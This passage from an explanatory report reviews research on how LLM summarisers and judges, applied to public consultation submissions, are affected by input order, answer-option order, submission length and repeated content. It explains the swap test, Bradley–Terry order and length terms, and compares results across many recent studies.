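| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of seven models | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

In several models, whichever group came first gained a clear advantage, and mixing the tweets removed most of it. Scores for writing quality hardly changed with the order, so an organisation that checked only whether its summaries read well would have missed the problem.

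Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the test, showed almost no order effect. Its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones, regardless of the groups' order in the prompt. This may be weak evidence of whose views the model reported, because the similarity measure responds to style as well as content, and a summary in standard English will resemble tweets in standard English.

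Olabisi and Agrawal found no position bias in summaries written by people either. However, those people read the tweets only in mixed order, and the models showed no notable position bias on that order. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people would also have favoured the first group if they had read the tweets in blocks.

Ma (2025) ran a cleaner test on a current type of model in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma formed 40 triplets of news articles about abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every triplet in all six possible orders, so each article appeared equally often in first, second and third place. This separated the effect of an article's position from the effect of its content.

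Articles in first place scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore than the same articles in second or third place, and scores for those two places did not differ. Position explained between 4% and 7% of the variation in the scores. This happened even though the prompt asked for an overview that "fairly represents all sides". But position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and whether the article supports the summary's statements. Ma concludes that the first article mainly influences the summary's framing and vocabulary. In a consultation, the first submission might then affect whether the summary calls a rule a "safeguard" or a "restriction", without changing which positions it reports.

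A larger test on news seems to contradict this. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise coverage of 181 events, with about four articles per event. They put a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first and used five measures to compare the summaries with those produced from a random order. None of the 195 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

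These measures could easily miss an order effect, because they do not record who benefits. For example, one measure is the gap between the most and the least represented political leaning. If a left-leaning article in first place pulled the summary left and a right-leaning one pulled it right, the gap could be the same size each time. It is also a little odd that none of the 195 tests was significant, since about ten would be by chance alone if the tests were independent. They were not independent, because they shared data, but the lack of any significant result suggests they may not have been very sensitive. Huang and colleagues did find a large bias of another kind. When the input contained equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, a classifier labelled only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content as centrist.

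### Hundreds of short comments

None of these studies resembles a large consultation, in which hundreds of people answer the same question in a few sentences each. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 300 opinions from US residents on each of ten questions, about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Five were yes-or-no questions and five were open-ended.

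To check whether a summary captured each opinion, Zhu and colleagues recruited another 4,500 people. Each person wrote down a view on one question, then rated a model's summary on how well it represented that view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts the four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from an opinion and a summary. They then applied it to summaries from 18 models.

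DeliberationJudge's predictions of representativeness correlate with people's ratings at only about 0.5, so they account for about a quarter of the variation. General-purpose language models predicted the ratings less accurately. The summarising models differed little, with averages across the four ratings ranging from 0.55 for the worst to 0.62 for the best, GPT-5-mini.

Zhu and colleagues tested order with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came near the bottom of that ranking, on inputs of 500 and 1,000 comments. They found no consistent order effect. Earlier versions of the paper mentioned order bias, and the current list of contributions still does, so readers could easily miscite the paper as evidence of that bias.

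Average scores rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the models fail to use larger inputs. It could also mean that the opinions begin to repeat. If the first hundred people have covered almost every common view, the next two hundred add little that a short summary could include, and even a perfect summariser's scores would level off.

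All the models were worse at representing people who said they held a minority opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. The gap in representativeness between those who answered yes and everyone else reached 0.08 for the question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for the question of how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is large, since the best and worst models differed by no more than 0.1.

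Some of the gap is appropriate, because a view that few people hold should get less space in a summary. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on tariffs because fewer participants placed themselves in the minority. They also say that people often hedge minority opinions. A comment such as "tariffs might help some factories, but I'm not sure" gives the summariser a less definite position to report than a plain yes, and it is also harder for DeliberationJudge to match to a summary. If hedging contributes to the gap, people with unusual views lose influence partly because of how they write.

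### Why the results differ

The evidence on order from the five studies looks like this:

| Study | Texts per summary | Models | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets | Seven, up to Claude 3 Opus | Strong in some models when grouped, little when mixed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 25 speeches | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | Strong in most models, weak in GPT-5 |
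| Ma | 3 articles | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small, for first place only |
| Huang and colleagues | About 4 articles | 13 open models | None detected |
| Zhu and colleagues | 500 or 1,000 comments | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-30B-A3B | None consistent |

The most convincing explanation for the gap between the parliamentary debates and DeliberationBank is that the two studies measured success differently. A member of parliament counts as represented only if the summary attributes the right view to that member by name, whereas a participant in DeliberationBank counts as represented if the summary contains their view, whoever supplied it. Suppose a model uses any one comment with a chance of 50% at the start of the prompt and 20% in the middle. A view that only one person holds has the same chance of reaching the summary. If ten people hold a view and all their comments are in the middle, the chance that the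 model uses at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Position therefore hardly affects whether a popular view appears, even though the model treats individual comments just as unequally.

On this account, order should matter most for rare views, so an average over all comments would tend to hide its effect. A direct test would put one unusual comment at different points among hundreds of ordinary ones and check whether the summary mentions it. But naming can't be the whole explanation, because order also had an effect with tweets and news articles, whose authors the models weren't asked to name.

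Length alone explains less. Tweets are shorter than both speeches and survey comments, yet they produced some of the largest effects. BART can take in only about 1,000 tokens, so it may have cut off the last tweets in each set, but PRIMERA, which was built for long inputs, had nearly the same gaps.

Newer models are not always less sensitive to order. Claude 3 Opus showed almost no order effect on tweets in 2024, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4 showed a strong one on speeches. The differences between model families look more informative. GPT-5 had a nearly flat curve on the debates, and its smaller relative GPT-5-mini showed no consistent effect on the comments. The DeliberationBank order test included none of the summarising models from the parliamentary study, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues might have found primacy if they had tested Claude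 Sonnet 4. All these models are more than a year old, so anyone who uses a current one has to test it separately.

Averaging can also hide an effect. If the first ten comments out of 1,000 each gained 0.2 in representativeness, the average for the first hundred would rise by only 0.02. The shuffled tweets show the same thing at the level of groups. On Sonnet 4's curve for the debates, a group that filled the first third of the prompt would have an average fidelity of 0.32, and groups in the second and last thirds would have 0.18 each. If the three groups were mixed at random, each would have an expected average of 0.23. The gap between groups would disappear, but whoever came first would still have a much higher fidelity than someone in the middle.

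Together, the studies suggest that order matters most when a summary draws on a few dozen distinct contributions and each should be recognisable in it, as with hearings, expert submissions and citizens' assemblies. In a mass survey, order probably has little effect on the common views but may still determine which rare ones appear.

### Who decides the order

In most consultations, nobody chose the order of replies with a language model in mind. An export from an online form usually lists them by filing time, so submitters can influence their position by replying on the first day or waiting until the last. To benefit, they would have to know how the aggregator behaves, because filing early would help with a model like Claude Sonnet 4, while filing late would help with Phi-4.

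Ordering submissions by filing time also creates blocks of related ones. When an organisation emails its members a link, their replies arrive within a few days of each other and end up side by side, like the tweets that Olabisi and Agrawal grouped by dialect. This can happen without the organisers intending it, and it may help or hurt their campaign depending on where the block falls.

An alphabetical list is harder to exploit, because few people would change their name to be listed earlier, but it favours the same names every time. A trade association whose name begins with A would come first in every consultation sorted this way, and surnames that are common in one community may cluster in the middle of the list.

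The staff who run the system have far more control over the order than any submitter. They choose how to sort the responses, and if the responses go to the model in batches, they also decide which ones share a prompt and in what order to merge the partial results. Consult, for example, batches responses by whether they agree with the proposal.

Batching doesn't make the result stable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reports how much the themes changed when Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the same customer feedback repeatedly, on a scale where 0 means no change. The score was 0.77 when the model received everything in one prompt, and 0.84 when ten workers each took a share and a final call combined their results. Only a system that tied the analysis to a taxonomy of themes lowered the score, to 0.10.

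With that much variation between reruns, an official who reorders the replies once and gets different themes has learned almost nothing about the effect of order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), which tests how models that handle both text and images respond to reordering, corrects for this noise in the same way as the invariance test. The noise also gives staff another way to influence the summary, because they can run it several times, in several orders, and publish the version they like best. Submitters could not tell from the published text that this had happened.

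## The order of submissions when a model compares or scores them

Order effects are easier to measure when a model compares submissions than when it summarises them, because each comparison involves only a few texts and ends in a verdict. A department might use comparisons to choose which replies to quote, rank proposals by importance, or pick between two drafts of a joint statement. Most of the evidence, however, comes from AI developers using an LLM to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the studies below tested consultation replies.

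### The swap test

An LLM judge can compare two texts at a time (*pairwise* judging), sometimes with the option of a tie, or pick the best of three or more (*listwise* judging). The *swap test* repeats a pairwise comparison with the texts in the opposite order. Suppose a judge reads Ana's submission, then Ben's, and picks Ana's. If it picks Ana's again when Ben's comes first, the verdict is consistent. If it switches to Ben's, it has picked the first text both times, which shows primacy. Picking the second text both times shows recency. For three texts, the test can use the orders Ana–Ben–Chloe, Ben–Chloe–Ana and Chloe–Ana–Ben, so that each text appears once in each position.

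Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, turn the results into two measures. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same text wins in both orders. *Preference fairness* captures the direction of the failures. If a judge picks the first text both times in *p* pairs and the second text both times in *r* pairs, out of *n* pairs in total, their formula simplifies to

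$$PF = \frac{r - p}{n}$$

A score of −1 means the judge always picks the first text, and a score of 1 means it always picks the second. A score of 0 means that failures favoring the first text balance those favoring the second.

Two judges with the same consistency can differ in fairness. Suppose each compares 100 pairs and gives a consistent verdict on 80. In the other 20, one judge picks the first text ten times and the second text ten times, so its fairness is 0. Its verdicts on those pairs are arbitrary, but nobody can exploit that by submitting early or late. The other judge picks the first text in all 20, so its fairness is −0.2, and people who submit early gain an advantage whenever the texts are shown in the order they were submitted.

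To separate order effects from rerun noise, Shi and colleagues also repeat identical prompts and check how often the most common verdict comes back.

### Close calls and opinions

Shi and colleagues ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations of answers to chatbot questions and software-development tasks. Position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two texts, and was largest when they were close in quality. It depended only weakly on their length. The direction of the bias often changed from one task to another, even for the same judge.

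The result about quality follows partly from how the quality gap is measured. Shi and colleagues calculate the gap from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%, and they count every inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge's verdict flips on half of the pairs, no candidate can have a win rate above 75%, so an order-sensitive judge makes texts look closer in quality than they are. The finding is still plausible, because a small effect of order can change a verdict only when the texts are otherwise nearly tied.

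Opinions often have no correct ranking. If one of two answers to a maths problem is wrong, a judge whose verdict flips with the order must have made a mistake at least once. But if one person wants lower speed limits and another wants to keep the current ones, there is no answer key for judging whose submission is better. A judge can reasonably decide which one cites more evidence, but it has much less to go on when deciding which is "more important" or "more convincing". Comparisons of opinions may therefore be close calls more often than comparisons of chatbot answers, and order may decide more of them. Checking the verdicts for accuracy would not reveal this, so the swap test would be the main way to find out.

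LLM judges also tend to name a winner when they have little reason to. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. When the models scored each answer separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale. When they compared the answers directly, they still usually picked a winner, and about 14% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

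### How large the bias is

In tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, eight models given two options over many trials chose the second about 61% of the time (Padolsey, *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*). Small changes to the prompt or the labels, such as "(A)" instead of "Response A", could move this figure by five to ten percentage points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by four to seven points but often did not remove it.

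Telling the judge to be fair did not reliably reduce position bias. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, an instruction to avoid this bias raised the judge's preference for the second option by more than five points. In another set-up that had been more balanced, a similar instruction led the judge to choose option A only 26.6% of the time. Asking for equal attention to all speakers was just as unreliable when models summarized parliamentary debates.

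Even a 61% preference for the second text adds up when a judge ranks many submissions. Suppose it compares 400 equally good submissions in every possible pair, always with the earlier one first. The earliest submission would win about 156 of its 399 comparisons and the latest about 243. If the verdicts are independent, chance typically changes each total by only about ten wins, so the final ranking would largely follow the order of submission, with the latest at the top. Choosing the order at random for each pair would remove this advantage.

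The average over eight models also hides large differences between judges. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three models compare summaries of the same news article in both orders. The judges could answer only with a letter, for one of the summaries or for a tie. This table covers the pairs in which the verdict depended on the order:

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First text both times | Second text both times | Other |
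|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a very strong preference for the second text. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference, and its estimate is compatible with zero. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three, was in between.

Yagubyan reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, a preference for the first text, because answer A won most of the comparisons on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). But the order was random in each run, and the paper also uses "A" as the name of a particular answer. On eight questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs. If "A" meant the first position, the judge must have ignored the content of those answers. It seems more likely that "A" meant a particular answer and that the judge preferred the same answer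 every time. In that case, the 72% is not evidence of position bias, and the BayesJudge result is the better guide to this model.

A tie option helps most when two texts are obviously equal. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), gave five judges 50 pairs of identical texts. The shares of verdicts for the first and second texts differed by at most four percentage points, so Soumik calls position bias negligible. However, a judge can easily recognise identical texts as a tie. Haiku 4.5 could also declare a tie between the news summaries, and it still picked the second one hundreds of times. Two people's opinions are more like the summaries, because they differ in content even when neither is better.

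Order also affects what people notice and choose, according to evidence cited in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026).

### Small bias in strong judges

The broadest recent test found much less bias in some models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers that experts had also judged. They define position bias as how far the first text's share of wins is from 50%, which shows the size of the bias but not its direction. For most judges, they also measured the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes with the order, and *test–retest reliability*, which is 1 when a judge always repeats its verdicts on identical prompts.

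| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 0.935 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed their verdicts. Their flip rates fell to about 2% on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. Most judges flipped more often there, and the average flip rate rose from 10% to 17%. Capability alone does not guarantee a low flip rate, as GPT-5.4's results show. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may differ for judges that reason at length.

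The last two rows show why a test needs to rerun the same prompt as well as swap the order. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flip about equally often when the order is swapped. Qwen almost always repeats its verdict when the prompt stays the same, so its flips must come mainly from the order. MiniMax varies more between identical runs, so some of its flips are ordinary noise. An official who only reran the same prompt would conclude that Qwen was the most reliable judge in the table.

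The flip rates are easier to interpret than the position-bias figures. If a judge never declares a tie, its position bias cannot exceed half its flip rate, because a flipped pair gives one position both wins instead of one. Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is about twice that limit, and GPT-5.4's is also above it. Ties probably explain this, since they lower the first text's share of wins even if the judge is impartial. Some of the larger position-bias figures may therefore be overstated.

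### A model with an order term

Haiku 4.5 looks heavily biased in BayesJudge but only mildly so in the tests by Norman and colleagues. A standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the *Bradley–Terry model*, shows how both results can be right. It gives each text a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. With an added order term *c*, the formula is

$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + c)}}$$

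where *a* is the score of the text shown first and *b* the score of the text shown second. A positive *c* favours the first text, and a negative *c* favours the second. Without an order effect, *c* is 0, equal texts each win half the time, and a text that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time.

The order term in BayesJudge is half of *c*, so its estimate of −2.35 for Haiku 4.5 becomes *c* = −4.7. The table shows what the three estimates imply, ignoring ties. The last two columns assume that one text is better by 1 and that the judge sees the pair in both orders.

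| Judge | *c* | First text wins if texts are equal | Better text wins, average of both orders | The two verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0 | 50% | 73% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 1% | 51% | 97% |

With Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the better text wins 2% of the time when it comes first and 99.7% of the time when it comes second. The average is 51%, barely above the 50% expected for a text of equal quality. Averaging over both orders therefore removes the position bias, but it cannot restore the judge's ability to tell good texts from slightly worse ones. GPT-4o-mini loses much less of this ability.

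The same order term has little effect when the texts differ greatly in quality. If one text is better by 7, a judge with *c* = −4.7 changes its verdict in only 9% of pairs, compared with 98% when the texts are equal. The 12.3% flip rate that Norman and colleagues measured for Haiku 4.5 is therefore compatible with a strong order effect if most of the pairs were easy to decide. MT-Bench compares answers from chatbots of quite different ability, while the summaries in BayesJudge all covered the same article and were probably closer in quality. The order term may also change with the task and the prompt. A department can't infer much from a low flip rate on easy pairs about how the judge would treat two reasonable opinions.

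An analyst can also estimate the order term and subtract it, instead of averaging it out. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, each of which saw the pairs in both orders. Haiku 4.5 is one of five judges it singles out as order-sensitive, which supports the BayesJudge result. In one test, where 95% of the comparisons kept the same display order, a method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the methods with an order term remained stable.

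Estimating the order term does not require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose Ana's text comes before Ben's, Ben's before Chloe's, and Chloe's before Ana's. The model's *log-odds* for each comparison, *a* − *b* + *c* in the formula, are the difference between two scores plus the order term. Adding the three comparisons cancels the scores and leaves 3*c*. In practice, the judge returns verdicts rather than probabilities, so the estimate needs many such comparisons.

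This calculation assumes that each text has one score that holds in every comparison, which may not be true. A judge might prefer Ana's submission to Ben's for its evidence, Ben's to Chloe's for its clarity, and Chloe's to Ana's for its originality. The calculation would then wrongly count these circular preferences as an order effect. Showing the judge each pair in both orders avoids the problem, because only the order changes between the two comparisons.

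### When swapping lowers accuracy

Many systems handle the swap more simply: they keep a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. Soumik tested this rule on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. Accuracy fell for all five judges:

| Judge | One order | Both orders, conflicts recorded as ties |
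|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The declines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. On a sample of 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the same rule increased every judge's agreement with human verdicts, but most of the increases were too small to rule out chance.

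The losses on LLMBar depend on how the test scores a tie. Every pair has a correct answer, so a tie always counts as wrong, even when the judge was right in one of the two orders. If a tie earned half a point, the swapped result would equal the average accuracy of the two single orders, as long as the judge declared no ties of its own. Treating disagreement between the orders as a tie discards correct verdicts along with incorrect ones, but swapping does not make the judge worse at reading the texts.

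Recording a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the submissions loses useful information if the department wants to find the submission that describes a regulation correctly. If the department is ranking two people's priorities, the changed verdict may mean that the judge has no good basis for a ranking, and a tie is then the more accurate result. With a judge like Haiku 4.5, though, nearly every close comparison would end in a tie, and a ranking would depend on the few pairs in which the judge was consistent.

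### The order of the answer options

A department can avoid comparisons by having a model score each submission separately, but the prompt still contains a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list affects the ratings. Six open models rated texts on a scale from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. The list appeared in ten different orders, so that each score was equally often in each place. A model without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time.

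When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. An instruction to ignore the order reduced the bias to 99% of its original strength, while adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it to 66%.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a judge rated a text on several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Padolsey found a smaller effect, with clarity scores about 3.5% lower when the judge rated clarity last.

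These shifts can change which candidate ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts per prompt, once with scores from a fixed order of options and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top candidate changed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes probably come from ties rather than position bias. A single rating is a whole number from 1 to 5, so several candidates can easily share first place, while averaging over ten orders separates them. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any place in the list, changed its top candidate in 21% to 38% of cases.

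In a consultation, all submissions would normally be scored against the same list of options, so the order of the options would not favour early or late filers. It could still distort the totals. If a model sorts replies on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" and tends to choose the last option, it will report more support than there is, and reversing the list would make it report more opposition. Xu and colleagues tested ratings of quality, so the size of this effect on stances is unknown. Ambiguous or hedged replies would be the most likely to change category, and clear statements would probably not be affected.

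## The length of a submission and the repetition of its points

Submitters control the length of their text much more directly than its place in the prompt. Length can affect the result in three ways. A model that compares or scores submissions may prefer longer text even when the extra words add nothing, which is known as *verbosity bias*. In flat summarisation, a long submission fills more of the prompt, so more of the text the model processes comes from one person. A long submission may also make more points that a summary could include, and this is the only one of the three that could justify giving it more influence.

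### Judges and longer text

LLM judges gained an early reputation for favouring length. Zheng and colleagues described the problem in 2023, in the study that introduced MT-Bench. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two answers of comparable quality. On questions that needed no calculation, it even preferred long, wrong answers to short, correct ones.

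In 2024, Dubois and colleagues responded with a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. Their method fits a regression to the verdicts. In simplified form, it adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + g\ell)}}$$

As before, *a* and *b* are the scores of the two texts. The new term contains $\ell$, which measures how much longer the first text is, and *g*, the strength of the judge's preference for length. Once the regression has estimated *g*, the analyst drops the length term and calculates how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. If two texts are equally good and $g\ell$ is 1, the longer one wins 73% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. Borisov and colleagues report that the corrected win rates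 were harder to raise by writing longer answers and agreed better with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. They also cite Hu and colleagues, who argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the correction may remove some deserved credit.

A more recent result for GPT-4o is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer where the human had chosen the shorter. Whether this shows bias depends on how often people preferred the shorter answer overall. If they preferred it in 59% of all pairs, a judge that made mistakes at random would produce the same split.

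Two other studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs that each contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the expansions, adding elaboration but no new facts, so the ideal verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter, and it runs from −1 to 1. Norman and colleagues instead used the ordinary chatbot answers in MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including the five that Soumik tested:

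| Judge | Soumik: preference for the expanded text | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. Soumik kept the facts the same and changed the length, so a judge has little reason to prefer the longer text. Norman and colleagues used answers from different chatbots, and these differed in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were better on average, an unbiased judge would produce a positive correlation, and a judge that penalised length could produce one near zero. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores length.

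The correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if length were unrelated to the verdicts, chance would typically move a correlation over 2,391 pairs about 0.02 away from zero, yet all 21 values are closer to zero than that. The judges saw the same pairs, so their values should move together somewhat, but this probably doesn't explain why they are all so small. The two display orders of each pair may have cancelled out in the calculation, which would give almost any consistent judge a value near zero. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one prompt template.

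Soumik's figures come from only 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which could be chance unless almost all the other verdicts were ties. The margins for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 22 and 20 verdicts, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that some judges reward padding, but much weaker evidence that Claude prefers brevity. One of its main claims is that every model prefers the shorter text, but its measurements contradict this.

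Judges can also favour extra length when it adds content. In another 25 pairs, Soumik set a complete answer against a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o came closest to what a consultation needs, because they preferred complete answers to cut ones but showed no clear preference for padded ones. None of the debiasing methods in the study reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

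Training a model not to favour long answers can make it penalise them. A *reward model* scores single answers, and AI developers use the scores to train chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct answer was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the shorter correct answer, but it usually succeeded with the padded one. Several newer models penalised the padding, sometimes so much that they preferred the incorrect answer. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues find that such training can overcorrect. An aggregator that scored submissions with one of these models could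 penalise someone for explaining a correct point at length.

Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by editing the models' internal activations. They averaged the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed the component along that direction from each answer's activations. A department that uses a commercial model through its public interface could not apply this fix itself because it has no access to the activations.

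### How much of the prompt one person fills

Length could matter even to a model with no preference for long submissions. Suppose 99 people write submissions of equal length and one person writes ten times as much. The long submission makes up 10/109, or about 9%, of the submitted text. If a summary weighted each submission by its number of tokens, this person would get about 9% of the weight instead of 1%. In a 600-word summary, that is about 55 words instead of six, which is enough to state a position and a reason for it.

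The imbalance is larger when most people write very little. If 390 people write 20 words each and ten write 1,500 words each, the ten make up 2.5% of the participants and supply 66% of the text. A model that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would weight submissions roughly in proportion to their length, but trained models do not do this. They could give padding less weight than its share of the tokens, or give a long, detailed submission even more.

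Few studies have measured how a document's length affects its share of a summary. Cunningham and colleagues used regressions to explain how well a summary represented each speaker, and included speaking order, language and party, but not the length of the speech. Huang and colleagues compared news inputs of under 1,200 words with inputs of over 2,500 and found that factual consistency was slightly lower for the longer inputs, by 0.04 to 0.06 for most models. They compared the total length of the input, so their result doesn't show whether the longest article in a set gets the most space.

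The closest evidence comes from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which measures fairness by each group's share of the tokens. Under one of its standards, *ratio fairness*, a group that wrote 30% of the source text should account for 30% of the summary. The paper applies this standard to summaries of transcripts from public debates and US Supreme Court hearings, treating each speaker as a group. In 97% of GPT-4's summaries of the hearings and 88% of its summaries of the debates, at least one speaker fell more than a fifth short of their share.

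These summaries did not follow token share closely. But the test is strict, because a summary fails if it neglects even one speaker out of as many as ten, and the scores don't show whether the neglected speakers were talkative or quiet. GPT-4 is also several generations old. As a standard for consultations, ratio fairness would entitle people who padded their submissions to more space in the summary.

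*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more suitable measure. It splits a summary into simple statements and estimates how likely each document is to support each one. It divides long documents into chunks of 100 words and, for each statement, counts only the best-matching chunk. A submission that repeats one point in ten chunks therefore scores about the same as one that makes it once, while a submission with ten different points can match ten statements. Li and colleagues did not use this measure to test the effect of length, and the average document length in the groups they compared differed by at most 35 words. A researcher could test that effect by padding one submission in a set to several lengths and checking whether the summary includes more of its points.

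### Saying the same thing twice

There is better evidence about repetition, though it comes from questions of fact. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models tables that disagreed about a detail of an invented person, place or event, such as a date of birth. The models had to choose between the two values. When each value appeared in one table, most models favoured a government source over a social media account. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved:

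| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| One table, credited to two accounts | 6.2 |

Repeated text influenced the models far more than the number of people behind it. One account that posted the same table twice gained almost as much influence as two accounts that agreed, and in both cases the models came to favour the social media version. Naming a second account above a single table added little.

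If summarisers behave the same way, a submitter could gain by restating a point. The result also suggests that if a department merges identical replies to save space and only notes that 200 people sent the same text, the model may give that support much less weight than it deserves.

Schuster and colleagues told the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. It worked better to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to keep the answer it had given without the repeated table. Together with a prompt to consider the credibility of the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media sources.

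Most of the effect of repeating a point may come from the first repetition. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested the Pythia family of small models with false statements about countries' capitals. When the false statement appeared twice before the question, models of every size favoured it over the capital they had memorised in 85% to 97% of cases. Four or eight copies added little.

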